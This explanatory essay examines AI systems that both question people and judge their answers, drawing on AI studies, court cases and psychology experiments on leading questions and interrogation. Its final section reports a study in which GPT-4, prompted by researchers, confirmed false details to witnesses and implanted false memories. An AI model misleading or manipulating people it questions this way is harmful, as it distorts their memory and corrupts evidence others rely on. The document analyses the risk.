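# When one AI system both questions a person and judges the answers

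## Asking, recording and judging: how the two roles can affect each other

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems both question a person and judge the answers. Developers have built them for job interviews, oral exams and border checks. The two roles can affect each other, because the questions determine what there is to judge, and the judgement so far can determine what the system asks next.

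Suppose an AI interviewer asks a candidate for a software job how to speed up a slow database search, and the candidate suggests a faster computer. The interviewer then asks whether an index (a sorted list that spares the database from reading every row) would help, and the candidate agrees. At the end, the same system scores the candidate against a list of points and gives full marks for "knows when to use an index", even though it suggested the index itself.

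Instructions that tell an AI to both help and assess a person are easy to find. *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025) includes the prompt for an AI that gives computer science students practice interviews. The prompt tells the AI to act as a hiring manager whose goal is to assess the candidate, and to give hints if the candidate is stuck. A considerate human interviewer would also give hints, but they make scoring difficult because a hint changes how much the next answer shows about the candidate's ability.

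### How a language model asks, records and judges

Elicitation is getting information from a person by asking questions and reacting to the answers. Judging is turning the answers into a score, grade, rating or decision. The record is the transcript or recording of the questions and answers, which a judge can use.

A large language model (LLM) does both jobs by continuing a text. The text begins with a prompt, a set of written instructions such as those for the hiring manager, followed by the conversation history. The model writes the next question, the person answers, and the software adds both to the text and feeds all of it back into the model. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that chat models typically work from the full history, including their own earlier replies. To get a score, a developer gives a model the record and a rubric,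 which lists the criteria and describes each level of performance, and asks for a grade on each criterion. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It may be the model that asked the questions, still in the same conversation, or another model that sees only the record.

Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, write the two roles as two functions of one record. After *i* questions the transcript is

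x_i = (q_1, s_1, …, q_i, s_i),

where each q is a question and each s is the person's answer in free text. A question selector maps x_i to a probability for each question still in the bank. A score function maps x_i to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the person has a given skill. Neither function needs the other's output during the interview, but the two meet in training. The selector earns a reward of 2|f − 0.5|, where f is the score a few questions later, so it learns to ask whatever makes the score function confident. Only the score function learns from the truth about the person's skill. If it is confidently wrong about some kind of person, the selector has no signal of its own that would correct the mistake.

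Many systems also keep a running assessment, a provisional judgement that they update during the conversation. For *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) built a job interviewer in which an LLM judge assigns a probability to "low", "medium" and "high" on every line of the rubric. The judge starts from the résumé and revises the probabilities after each answer. A second read is a fresh judgement of the whole record, made after the conversation and without the running assessment. It is one form of role separation, which means giving elicitation and judging to different people, models or processes, or to one model at different times with different information.

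Where one system holds both roles, distortion can travel by four routes:

- The question puts content into the answer.
- The running assessment steers the next question.
- The judge keeps to its earlier opinion.
- The person reads the judge's opinion from the questions.

### The question puts content into the answer

A leading question suggests an answer or assumes a fact the person has not stated. Scaffolding is the wider term for hints or content that the interviewer supplies and the person then uses in an answer. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran five AI interviewers with 450 people and had an LLM judge count the interviewers' leading questions. On this and related measures, the judge agreed with three experienced annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, so a program can flag leading questions roughly as reliably as a person can. Some styles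 of research interview use leading questions on purpose, but in an assessment they do harm, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can do.

Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate knows a point. Asked an open question ("How would you speed this up?"), a candidate who knows the point mentions it with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't mentions it by a lucky guess with probability 0.05. An unprompted mention is therefore 12 times as likely from a candidate who knows the point. It raises the odds that the candidate knows it from even to 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%.

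Now suppose the open question fails. That is evidence too: 40% of knowers miss the point and 95% of non-knowers do, so the probability that this candidate knows it drops to about 30%. The interviewer tries a leading question ("Would an index help?"). Of the knowers who missed the point, 95% agree. So do 70% of the non-knowers, because the question contains the answer and agreeing costs nothing. The probability that a candidate who agrees knows the point is

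(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.38 / 1.045 ≈ 36%.

Agreement has moved the estimate from 30% to 36%. A judge who scores that agreement as an unprompted mention says 92%. With 2,000 candidates, half of them knowers, the outcomes look like this:

| What the candidate does | Knowers | Non-knowers | Share who know the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the point unprompted | 600 | 50 | 92% |
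| Agrees after the leading question | 380 | 665 | 36% |
| Does neither | 20 | 285 | 7% |

A judge who gives the top two rows the same credit passes 1,695 candidates, of whom only 58% know the point. These numbers are invented, but the error occurs in practice. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a chat-based exam at the University of Illinois in which the live evaluator gave students credit for its own hints. To avoid this error, a judge needs a record that includes the questions, because an answer like "Yes, an index would help" can look like knowledge when the question had already suggested an index.

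### The running assessment steers the next question

Adaptive probing means choosing each follow-up question based on the answers so far. It doesn't necessarily bias a judge who accounts for which questions were asked, but it can leave little evidence on record about topics that seemed not worth asking about, given the system's assessment at the time.

LLMs measurably tend to test a guess with examples that agree with it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven LLMs a version of a classic psychology task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. If the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the guess is "even numbers rising by two", trying 8, 10, 12 teaches the model little, while trying 1, 2, 3 could refute the guess. One model, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, proposed about seven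 triples that agreed with its guess for every one that contradicted it, and it found 41% of the rules. When the researchers told it to try triples opposite to the last one in some respect, it proposed contradicting triples far more often and found 61%. Across the models, instructions of this kind raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In an interview, the equivalent of a contradicting triple is a question whose answer could lower a high running score or raise a low one.

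Medical interviews show how the narrowing affects a record. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, had LLMs question simulated patients with several diseases at once. In one experiment, 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases, went through the consultation twice, opening once with the symptoms of each disease. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the disease whose symptoms came first about twice as often as the other, although it was instructed to keep investigating after a first likely diagnosis.

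Another of their experiments separates the asking from the judging. A fixed statistical classifier read the evidence from consultations with patients who had two respiratory diseases. It recovered the opening diagnosis in 90.5% of cases when a decision tree had chosen the questions, and in 75.6% when GPT-5.6 had chosen them. The same classifier judged both sets, uninfluenced by any earlier judgment, so the difference came from the worse evidence that GPT-5.6's questions had produced. A second read can therefore correct a score that was too generous, but it can't recover information that the questions failed to collect.

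One remedy is to make the running assessment visible. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) required LLMs that interviewed simulated psychiatric patients to list, at every turn, the disorders they still considered possible. The researchers compared each list with the disorders that the patient's answers so far had not ruled out. Across five models and two test settings, the lists omitted on average between 35% and 54% of the disorders still open. Two psychiatrists' ratings of the lists correlated only moderately (0.43) with the overall measure of list quality, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. A model that drops a disorder from its list too early may well never ask about it.

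Another remedy is to hide the running assessment from the interviewer altogether. Stuart and colleagues tried this with 30 simulated applicants and found that an interviewer that could not see the judge's current belief moved that belief about as far as one that could. They used the uninformed interviewer for the rest of their work. Their simulated interviews were simple, and a model can probably infer much of the belief from the transcript anyway.

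### The judge keeps to its earlier opinion

Consistency pressure pushes a judge to keep to an earlier opinion, or a person to repeat earlier answers. In an LLM, it arises because the earlier opinion is often part of the text that the model continues. Huang and colleagues give an example from programming. A user asked for code that groups data by one method and later asked for a different method. With its earlier reply in the history, the model carried over a setting from the old method and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

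In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes how an LLM judge rates a text. Eight LLM judges rated the same 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and gave its earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

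The same researchers asked GPT-4.1 to relabel 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of the errors when it did not see the old label and 11% when it did. In a related test on messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts removed the loss of accuracy. The same instruction did not help in a test with numerical scores. The note also mentioned the number of attempts, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

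Unlike a random score, a running assessment is based on real answers, so keeping to it is often right. Stuart and colleagues compared a judge that saw its own previous belief with one that started afresh from the full record at every turn. When an applicant merely repeated something, the judge's belief should not have changed. The judge that saw its previous belief held steady in 87% of these tests, while the fresh judge almost never did, so its estimates changed without new evidence. When an applicant took back a claim that had supported a "high" level, the judge that saw its previous belief lowered it in 92% of tests, nearly as often as the fresh judge (95%). These retractions were clear-cut, though. The test would be harder for a judge that had misread an early answer and then met only vague hints of its mistake.

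### The person reads the judge's opinion from the questions

A candidate sees no scores during an interview but can infer a good deal about them from the questions. If the interviewer returns to a topic, the last answer probably fell short. Stuart and colleagues would hide the judge's belief from applicants in real use, but this works only to the extent that the choice of questions doesn't reveal it. When an examiner keeps probing until the person has met every criterion, as the one in Illinois came to do, an attentive student can tell from each further question that something is still missing.

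One of the interviewers that Ivey and colleagues tested repeated its question whenever the answer seemed insufficient. One participant noticed and eventually replied, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Participants who found a question uncomfortable often used a report button or left a note afterwards instead of telling the interviewer, so a judge reading only the transcript would have missed their discomfort.

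A strategic candidate, meaning a person who shapes answers to what they think the judge rewards, can make use of such signals, for example by trying a different answer when a question is repeated. The volunteers in this study were answering questions about weight, politics and work for research, with no job or grade at stake. Their irritation is therefore good evidence that people read the questions, but weak evidence of how far they would adapt their answers.

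### The case for joining the roles

An interviewer asks better questions when it is told what the judge needs. In the trial by Stuart and colleagues, interviewers that could read the rubric moved the judge's belief further than interviewers that could not. Follow-ups can also resolve an ambiguous answer without giving the point away. In the earlier example, a candidate who missed the open question had a 30% probability of knowing the point. If a neutral "Can you say more?" gets half of the candidates in this position who know the point to mention it, and 5% of those who don't, a mention raises the probability to 81%. Agreement with the leading question raised it to only 36%, and the difference comes from the wording of the follow-up.

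Some people need the second chance more than others. Du and colleagues observe that modest people leave relevant skills out of their self-descriptions, and they quote a LinkedIn finding that women in the United States list 11% fewer skills than men, even in similar jobs and with similar experience. A judge who scores only what people volunteer will score modest people lower than equally skilled people who list more. Du and colleagues' system asks about the missing information, using questions that humans wrote beforehand and that anyone concerned can inspect.

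Human examiners are often inconsistent with one another. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people graded programming work with a shared rubric and showed almost no agreement, and another which found that differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results in a British clinical exam for doctors. A single LLM judge applies the same rubric to everyone, although adaptive questions still give each person a different exam. This consistency also lasts only until the model is replaced. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)*, which draws on 14,882 judge calls, finds that a new model can rank the same work in a different order, so no single adjustment can restore the old scores. It recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples before using it to score anything that matters.

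Low cost is the most obvious attraction. A typical attempt at the Illinois exam cost about $0.27, less than a minute of a human examiner's time would cost. This is a strong reason to use an AI examiner but a weak reason to let the running assessment settle the grade, because a second read of the finished record would add only one model call to the roughly twenty that a typical attempt already involved.

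## Human precedents: judges who investigated and interrogators who presumed guilt

American courts have ruled on when it is unfair for the same person to question someone and judge the answers. Psychologists have given interviewers a belief about a stranger, then recorded what the interviewers asked, how the stranger answered and how other people interpreted the recording. The court cases mostly concern how questioning affects the judge, while the experiments also show how it affects the person answering, which a second reading of the answers can't undo.

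### A judge who questioned witnesses in secret

In the 1950s, Michigan law allowed a single judge to act as a "one-man grand jury" and summon witnesses for secret questioning about suspected crimes. One such judge, investigating gambling and police bribery in Detroit, questioned a policeman named Murchison at length and concluded that Murchison had lied under oath. Another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer present. The judge charged both men with contempt of court, tried them himself in open court and convicted them.

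The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both convictions in *In re Murchison* (1955). One reason was that the judge had become part of the prosecution and could no longer be wholly disinterested. He seems to have seen himself as part of the prosecution too. When Murchison's lawyer asked for a two-day delay, the judge wanted to know about a possible alibi so that "we could do some checking and investigating ourselves".

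The other reason was what the judge remembered from the secret session. When he found White guilty, he mentioned that White had been "almost insolent" there, and he acknowledged that this "wouldn't appear on the record". White had no good way to dispute it, because he could call no disinterested witness to the session and his lawyer could not properly cross-examine the judge trying the case. If the judge had testified about White's manner, he would have had to rule on his own testimony.

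Three justices dissented. They pointed out that other officials had attended the questioning, that a transcript existed, that both men had received a full public hearing with lawyers, and that nobody had shown the judge was biased. They added that federal judges could punish a contempt without any hearing if they had witnessed it in open court. There was a transcript, as the dissenters said, but it didn't solve White's problem, because it preserved only words and the judge had relied on White's manner.

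An AI interviewer can also act on information missing from the record. A system that processes speech may respond to a hesitation or tone of voice that the transcript omits. A system that keeps a running assessment may discard it when the conversation ends. In either case, the person can't contest the impression, and a later reviewer can't check it.

### A medical board that investigated and then ruled

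Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical examining board could both investigate doctors and suspend their licences. In 1973 it investigated allegations that Duane Larkin, who performed abortions at an office in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and split fees with other people.

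The board first heard witnesses in a session closed to the public. Larkin's lawyer was there throughout but could not cross-examine them. The board then scheduled a second hearing, where Larkin could contest the evidence and the board would decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower federal court stopped this hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

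The Court presumed that officials are honest and can keep an open mind. A judge who finds enough evidence for an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial, and an acquittal doesn't mean the warrant was a mistake. Anyone who objects to combined roles must therefore show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, the risk of prejudgement is too high. Larkin had offered no specific reason to think so.

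The Wisconsin board, like the Michigan judge, had investigated and accused the person it was going to judge, so involvement in the prosecution can't easily explain why the two cases came out differently. The clearest difference is what the accused could see and answer. Larkin's lawyer had heard the same witnesses as the board, and Larkin would have had a chance to rebut them before any suspension, but White had to answer an impression that existed only in the judge's memory.

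*Withrow* settles what the Constitution forbids, but good practice requires more than the Constitution does. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* attributes to the decision the view, accepted for decades, that a federal agency may investigate, charge and judge. After the lower court's ruling, the board itself separated these roles more than the Supreme Court later required, by assigning each new case to one member to investigate and keeping the other members out of the investigation.

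The opinion also distinguishes cases in which the law requires a review of an earlier decision. The reviewer must then be someone other than the person who made the decision. An AI interviewer that checked its own score in the same conversation would not meet that requirement.

### Separation inside one agency

Congress had already gone further than the Constitution requires. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Under its section 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise the people who do, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The employee who presides over the hearing generally may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and can take part. That employee also may not be supervised by an investigator or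 prosecutor.

Under these rules, the judge can still learn what the investigator knows, but only through a public channel, where the other side can hear it and reply. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court described the section as an internal separation that Congress required to reduce the unfairness of putting all these roles in one agency. The U.S. Supreme Court had read the Act similarly in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, a 1950 deportation case. The immigration inspector who presided over the hearing had not investigated the case, but the Court still held that deportation hearings had to follow the Act, one of whose basic purposes was to stop one person from being both prosecutor and judge.

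However, section 554(d) exempts agency heads, who commonly approve a complaint and later rule on it. It also exempts decisions on initial licences and public utility rates. An AI company that borrowed the rule would have to decide whether to exempt its own equivalent of the agency head, perhaps a model that supervises both the interviewer and the judge.

### The argument for one questioner and judge, and Fuller's reply

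Combining the two roles makes the most sense when nobody else will ask the necessary questions. In American disability claims, a Social Security examiner both develops the facts and decides the claim. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1971. An applicant without a lawyer may not know which medical details matter, but the examiner does and can ask for a missing one before its absence leads to a denial. AI interviewers showed a similar advantage in the trial by Stuart and colleagues, where those that could read the scoring rubric asked more informative questions.

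Inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, extends this idea to criminal trials. A judge leads the questioning, whereas in an American court the two sides' lawyers do most of it. Supporters argue that a judge who is looking for the truth has no reason to leave out a fact that hurts one side, and that the result depends less on who can afford the better lawyer. Even so, these systems separate some of the investigating from the judging. In France, an investigating judge gathers the evidence in the most serious cases and is barred from judging them afterwards. The presiding judge at trial questions the defendant and helps decide the verdict, but the questioning takes place in open court, in front of lawyers who have had access to the same file.

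The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a well-known argument against relying on the judge alone, in a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibility that he signed with the lawyer John Randall. A judge without advocates has to work out the best case for each side in turn and then choose between them. Making the best case for a side means seeing the dispute from that side's point of view, and it is hard to do this for both sides and then be neutral.

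Fuller thought that a familiar pattern usually seems to emerge early, and the judge gives the case a label. At first the label only guides the inquiry. But the judge is struck by evidence that fits it and pays less attention to evidence that doesn't, and the label gradually becomes the conclusion. Opposing advocates slow this down by keeping both interpretations under consideration until the judge has heard everything.

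This argument doesn't depend on the judge having a private memory or a stake in the outcome. It applies to an honest judge who has a complete transcript, so the presumption of honesty in *Withrow* doesn't rebut it. But it is a psychological claim, and Fuller supported it with observation and reasoning, not experiments.

### Questions chosen to fit a hypothesis

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) tested whether a guess about someone shapes the questions people ask. They gave each of 58 University of Minnesota students a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert. Each student then chose 12 interview questions from a list of 26 to find out whether a stranger matched the description.

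Nine other students had sorted the list beforehand. They thought people would ask 11 of the questions of a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and 10 of a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?" They considered the other five neutral. Students who were testing for extraversion or introversion chose more of the questions that matched that trait.

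The researchers then looked for a way to stop this. They told some students that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that 23 were. The first group thought the stranger was less likely to be an extravert, but both groups chose much the same questions. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions didn't help either. Of the 30 students offered the money, only two planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

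In another experiment, 40 students carried out their interviews, half testing for extraversion and half for introversion. Twelve listeners who knew nothing of the hypotheses heard excerpts containing only the answers, and rated the people in the extraversion interviews as more extraverted overall. The researchers assigned people to the two kinds of interview at random, so the questions are the likely cause. The published statistics imply a gap of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, but with only 20 interviews of each kind, the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice that.

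In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) went back to these 40 interviews and found that people had accepted the assumption in the question 97% of the time. It made little difference whether they had the trait the question assumed. Most people have been lively at some party and bored at another, so they can answer either kind of question truthfully. People do sometimes reject the assumption. Swann once heard a very introverted person answer the question about livening up a party with "I have never been to a party in my life."

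Later researchers objected that the list of questions had produced much of the result. Students had to choose 12 questions and only five were neutral, so at least seven of their choices had to lean towards either extraversion or introversion. The extravert questions were the obvious choice for a student told to check for extraversion. When experimenters in the 1980s offered questions that differed in how well they separate extraverts from introverts, people mostly preferred the ones that do it well.

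This criticism weakens the claim that people naturally seek confirmation, but not the finding about answers. Asking about a suspected trait is fairly harmless if the person can honestly answer no. An introvert can say no to "Do you enjoy parties?" but, when asked how they liven up a party, has to reject the premise to say that they don't. Biased questions can mislead even an interviewer with no opinion about the person, so a developer who gives an AI interviewer a fixed set of questions should check whether someone who lacks the trait could easily say so.

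### Interrogators who expected guilt

*Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003) reports an experiment in which students were questioned about a mock theft and the researchers knew who was guilty. The researchers divided 104 psychology students into 52 pairs, each with a suspect and an interrogator. Half of the suspects were guilty and half were innocent, but the researchers told all of them to convince the interrogator that they were innocent. They led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent. They assigned the pairs at random, 13 to each of the four combinations of expectation and actual guilt.

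Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques, and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. They also pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent, plausibly because a truthful denial sounds like stubbornness to an interrogator who has already decided it is a lie. Kassin's *On the Psychology of Confessions* describes the same pattern in real cases, where interrogators are highly confrontational with innocent suspects despite or because of their denials.

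For the second phase, 78 students each listened to recordings of four interrogations, one from every combination. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect, and some both. They judged whether each suspect was guilty and rated how anxious and defensive the suspect was and how plausible the alibi sounded. They found suspects more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt. *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* reports in its summary that these suspects also seemed "somewhat more guilty", which suggests only a modest effect on the verdicts. The experiment was also small, with an average of only two listeners per recording in each of the three listening conditions.

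Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008) later isolated the effect of the questions. They gave students a chance to cheat on a test, then asked them either ten guilt-presuming questions ("Are you ashamed of what you did?") or ten neutral ones ("What happened when the researcher left the room?"). The style of questioning had no direct effect on how many students confessed, but the guilt-presuming questions made students seem more culpable to independent listeners, particularly if the students were innocent. A system that asks such questions can therefore distort the evidence it judges even if it elicits no false statements.

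Reid, a firm that sells interrogation training, published an objection, *Response to Kassin Research* (2004). It relies on an analysis by Pete Blair of Michigan State University, who argues that the 2003 experiment confuses interviews with interrogations. In this kind of police work, investigators first interview a suspect to gather information, and interrogate only if they come to believe the suspect is guilty. On that view, a presumption of guilt is a normal starting point for an interrogation.

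The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the distinction is real. Students who had just heard that most suspects were guilty were in a different position from detectives with evidence against a particular person. However, the objection relies on investigators judging accurately at the first stage, and Kassin reports that they wrongly judge innocent people guilty there too. In an experiment by Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), police officers who heard prison inmates' true and false confessions could not tell them apart better than chance, although they were more confident than students.

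An AI system follows the same two stages if it switches to tougher questions once its suspicion score passes a threshold. It needs evidence that the score is accurate before the switch, because later answers will partly reflect the tougher questions.

### Why a separate judge can inherit the error

Role separation would have helped White, because a different judge, working from the record, would not have seen the manner that was held against White. It would also help with Fuller's problem, since someone who did not conduct the inquiry has no early label to defend. But the listeners in the 2003 experiment had asked no questions and had no earlier opinion about the suspects, and the interrogators' expectations still influenced them by changing how the suspects sounded.

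Swann and colleagues tested whether judges who hear an interviewer's questions make allowances for them. They used recordings in which the same women answered a set of extravert questions and a set of introvert questions, so any difference between a woman's two recordings came from the interview, not her personality. In the first experiment, 155 male students rated the women from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more extraverted. Students who heard no recording gave an average rating of 4.40. A second experiment, with 198 men and recordings of one woman, included a group who learned that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl.

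| What the listener heard | First experiment: introvert questions | First experiment: extravert questions | Told of random draw: introvert questions | Told of random draw: extravert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 | 3.87 | 4.89 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 | 3.81 | 4.76 |

In the first experiment, listeners who heard only the questions assumed that the interviewer had a reason for asking them. Learning about the random draw removed that effect entirely, but it made little difference to listeners who also heard the answers. They still rated the same woman almost a point more extraverted after the extravert questions. Nearly everyone who heard about the draw believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. In the first experiment, listeners who heard only the questions also recognised that they were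 biased, while those who heard the answers as well noticed no more bias than people who had heard no interview.

A judge needs the questions to correct for their effect on the answers, as the database example in the first section showed, but these listeners had the questions and largely failed to use them. Telling an LLM judge to consider how each answer came about might make it more careful, but a developer would have to test that, for example by giving the judge two interviews in which the same person answers differently slanted questions.

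Even a judge who corrects perfectly for accusing questions can't recover the information they destroy. Suppose that, under neutral questioning, 60% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones sound defensive. If half of all suspects are guilty, a defensive suspect is guilty with probability 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 67%. Now suppose that accusing questions raise the rates to 75% of the guilty and 65% of the innocent. The probability falls to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.65), or 54%. A separate judge who doesn't know about the change will still estimate 67%, while one who knows its exact effect will correctly estimate 54%, barely above the 50% chance of guilt before any questioning. These figures are invented, but whenever questioning makes guilty and innocent people behave more alike, their behaviour becomes weaker evidence for any judge.

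In the medical interviews by Kesmen and colleagues, the questions left gaps in the evidence that a careful second reader might notice. When an interrogation makes an innocent person sound defensive, the problem is harder to detect because the record looks complete.

The remedy therefore has to start before the judging. In a review of research on false confessions, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) recommend recording whole interviews from a neutral camera angle and requiring evidence for suspicion before an interrogation begins. The recording helps a later judge see the pressure, and the evidence requirement can prevent some of it. Auditors can check an AI interviewer for the same weakness by planting false information about a person, much as the 2003 researchers did with their interrogators.

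If the questioning has gone wrong, a new interview with neutral questions helps more than a new judge. Some of the damage may fade before the new interview. Swann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had answered introvert questions later described themselves as more introverted, but the effect disappeared within several days. A new interview will not help, though, if the first one has changed what the person remembers.

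## A witness-interview chatbot that created false memories

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI interviewer can change what a witness remembers. One of them, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, has studied this effect with human interviewers since the 1970s. In a 1974 experiment, she and a colleague showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates changed with the verb in the question, for example "collided" or "contacted". The 2024 experiment added an interviewer that told witnesses whether their answers were right.

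### One robbery and four conditions

The researchers recruited 200 adults online. Each watched a silent security-camera video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery in a shop, and then played Pac-Man for as long again. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
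- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same questions one at a time. The researchers introduced the chatbot as an AI police chatbot, and it made no comment on the answers.
- The generative-chatbot group also met an "AI police chatbot" with the same questions, but OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a reply to each answer.

Each misleading question contained a false detail but was about something else. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but a witness could answer yes or no about the camera without disputing the car. The false details in the other four questions were a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

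After another short break, all four groups took a memory test of 25 questions, with answers from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five questions were directly about the false details, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" The researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

### What the witnesses reported

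| Group | Misleading questions | Feedback on answers | False details reported straight away | False details reported after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | Yes | No | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | Yes | No | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | Yes | Yes | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure means that people in the generative-chatbot group reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details. It is not the percentage of people who had a false memory, although the paper sometimes describes it that way.

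Misleading questions on a form doubled the rate of false reports. Asking the same questions in a scripted chat added about five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's replies added nearly ten more. That increase is statistically significant but imprecise, because the published averages and spreads are consistent with a true increase of anywhere from about zero to 20 points. There is much stronger evidence of a gap between the generative chatbot and the control group, which is roughly 17 to 34 points.

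A week later, the generative-chatbot group's rate had barely changed, but the control group's had nearly doubled. Nobody had asked the control group a misleading question, but the first memory test they took mentioned a car and a tattoo, which may have been enough to make these details feel familiar. The generative chatbot still produced clearly more false reports than the control condition, but the difference between it and the survey or scripted chatbot was now small enough that chance could explain it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a misleading conversation has a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that the feedback has a lasting effect of its own.

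### How the chatbot's verdict worked

One exchange about the car shows the process step by step:

1. The question mentions the car as if it were an established fact.
2. The witness answers yes, probably thinking about the camera.
3. GPT-4 assesses the answer. Its prompt tells it to approve the false version as well as the true one, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence".
4. The reply begins "Your answer is correct". It repeats the false detail, adds that the camera probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praises the witness's attention to detail.
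5. The memory test asks about the car itself, which the witness has by now read about three times.

In the fourth step, the system gives a judgement while it is still questioning the witness. A witness who had seen only the question might have wondered where the car came from, but the reply appeared to confirm that there was one, and it came from a police system that seemed to hold other evidence. In the interrogation experiment by Kassin and colleagues, suspects could only sense the interrogator's opinion from the questions, whereas this system told witnesses its judgement directly.

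Disagreeing with the chatbot didn't necessarily protect witnesses from forming false memories. One witness wrote, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, that the tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had seen it. The witness later reported seeing a tattoo. This is a single case, but it shows how a chatbot's verdict can give people a reason to distrust an accurate memory.

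The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the verdict, because GPT-4's replies also repeated the false details and elaborated on them. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that both confirmation and repetition matter. In a 2001 experiment, confirming feedback increased witnesses' false memories of things they had made up, and in a 1996 experiment, repeating a suggestion made people more likely to remember it as real. A new experiment could separate the two effects by including one chatbot that says only "correct" and another that repeats the detail without a verdict.

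False reports also make true ones less useful to whoever judges the witness's statement. Suppose there is an even chance that the robbers came by car, and that 80% of witnesses would report a car if there had been one. If 10.8% report a car when there was none, as in the control group, the probability that a reported car existed is 88% (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.108)). If 36.4% do, as with the generative chatbot, the probability is 69%. The 80% is invented, and the 10.8% and 36.4% are averages over five different details.

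Agreement among several witnesses would normally settle such a matter, but it proves much less if one chatbot suggested the same car to all of them. Rereading the chatbot's transcripts could expose the problem, because the car first appears in one of the chatbot's questions. The problem would be undetectable to anyone who read only the witnesses' later statements to the police.

### What the experiment leaves open

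The researchers deliberately wrote misleading questions and instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false answers, so the results show how much harm such feedback can do but not how often ordinary AI interviewers give it. No human interviewer gave the same feedback for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI is more dangerous than a person in this role.

The test also can't fully separate memory from belief. A witness might choose 5 out of 7 for the car because a police chatbot had seemed to confirm it, without picturing a car. The answer is wrong either way, but a witness who only believed the chatbot could probably correct the mistake after learning that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment did not test this.

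Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the generative chatbot as in the control group. Every false memory scored at least 1 on their confidence scale, so the control group's average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Part of the difference in confidence therefore reflects the difference in the number of false memories.

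The researchers predicted that age, gender and education would affect how easily people were misled, but none made a measurable difference. How trustworthy people found the AI made no measurable difference either, which is some evidence against the idea that the chatbot misled people mainly through its authority. People with less experience of chatbots, more experience of AI in general or more interest in crime reported more false details. The analysis included 16 characteristics, so these three findings need testing again.

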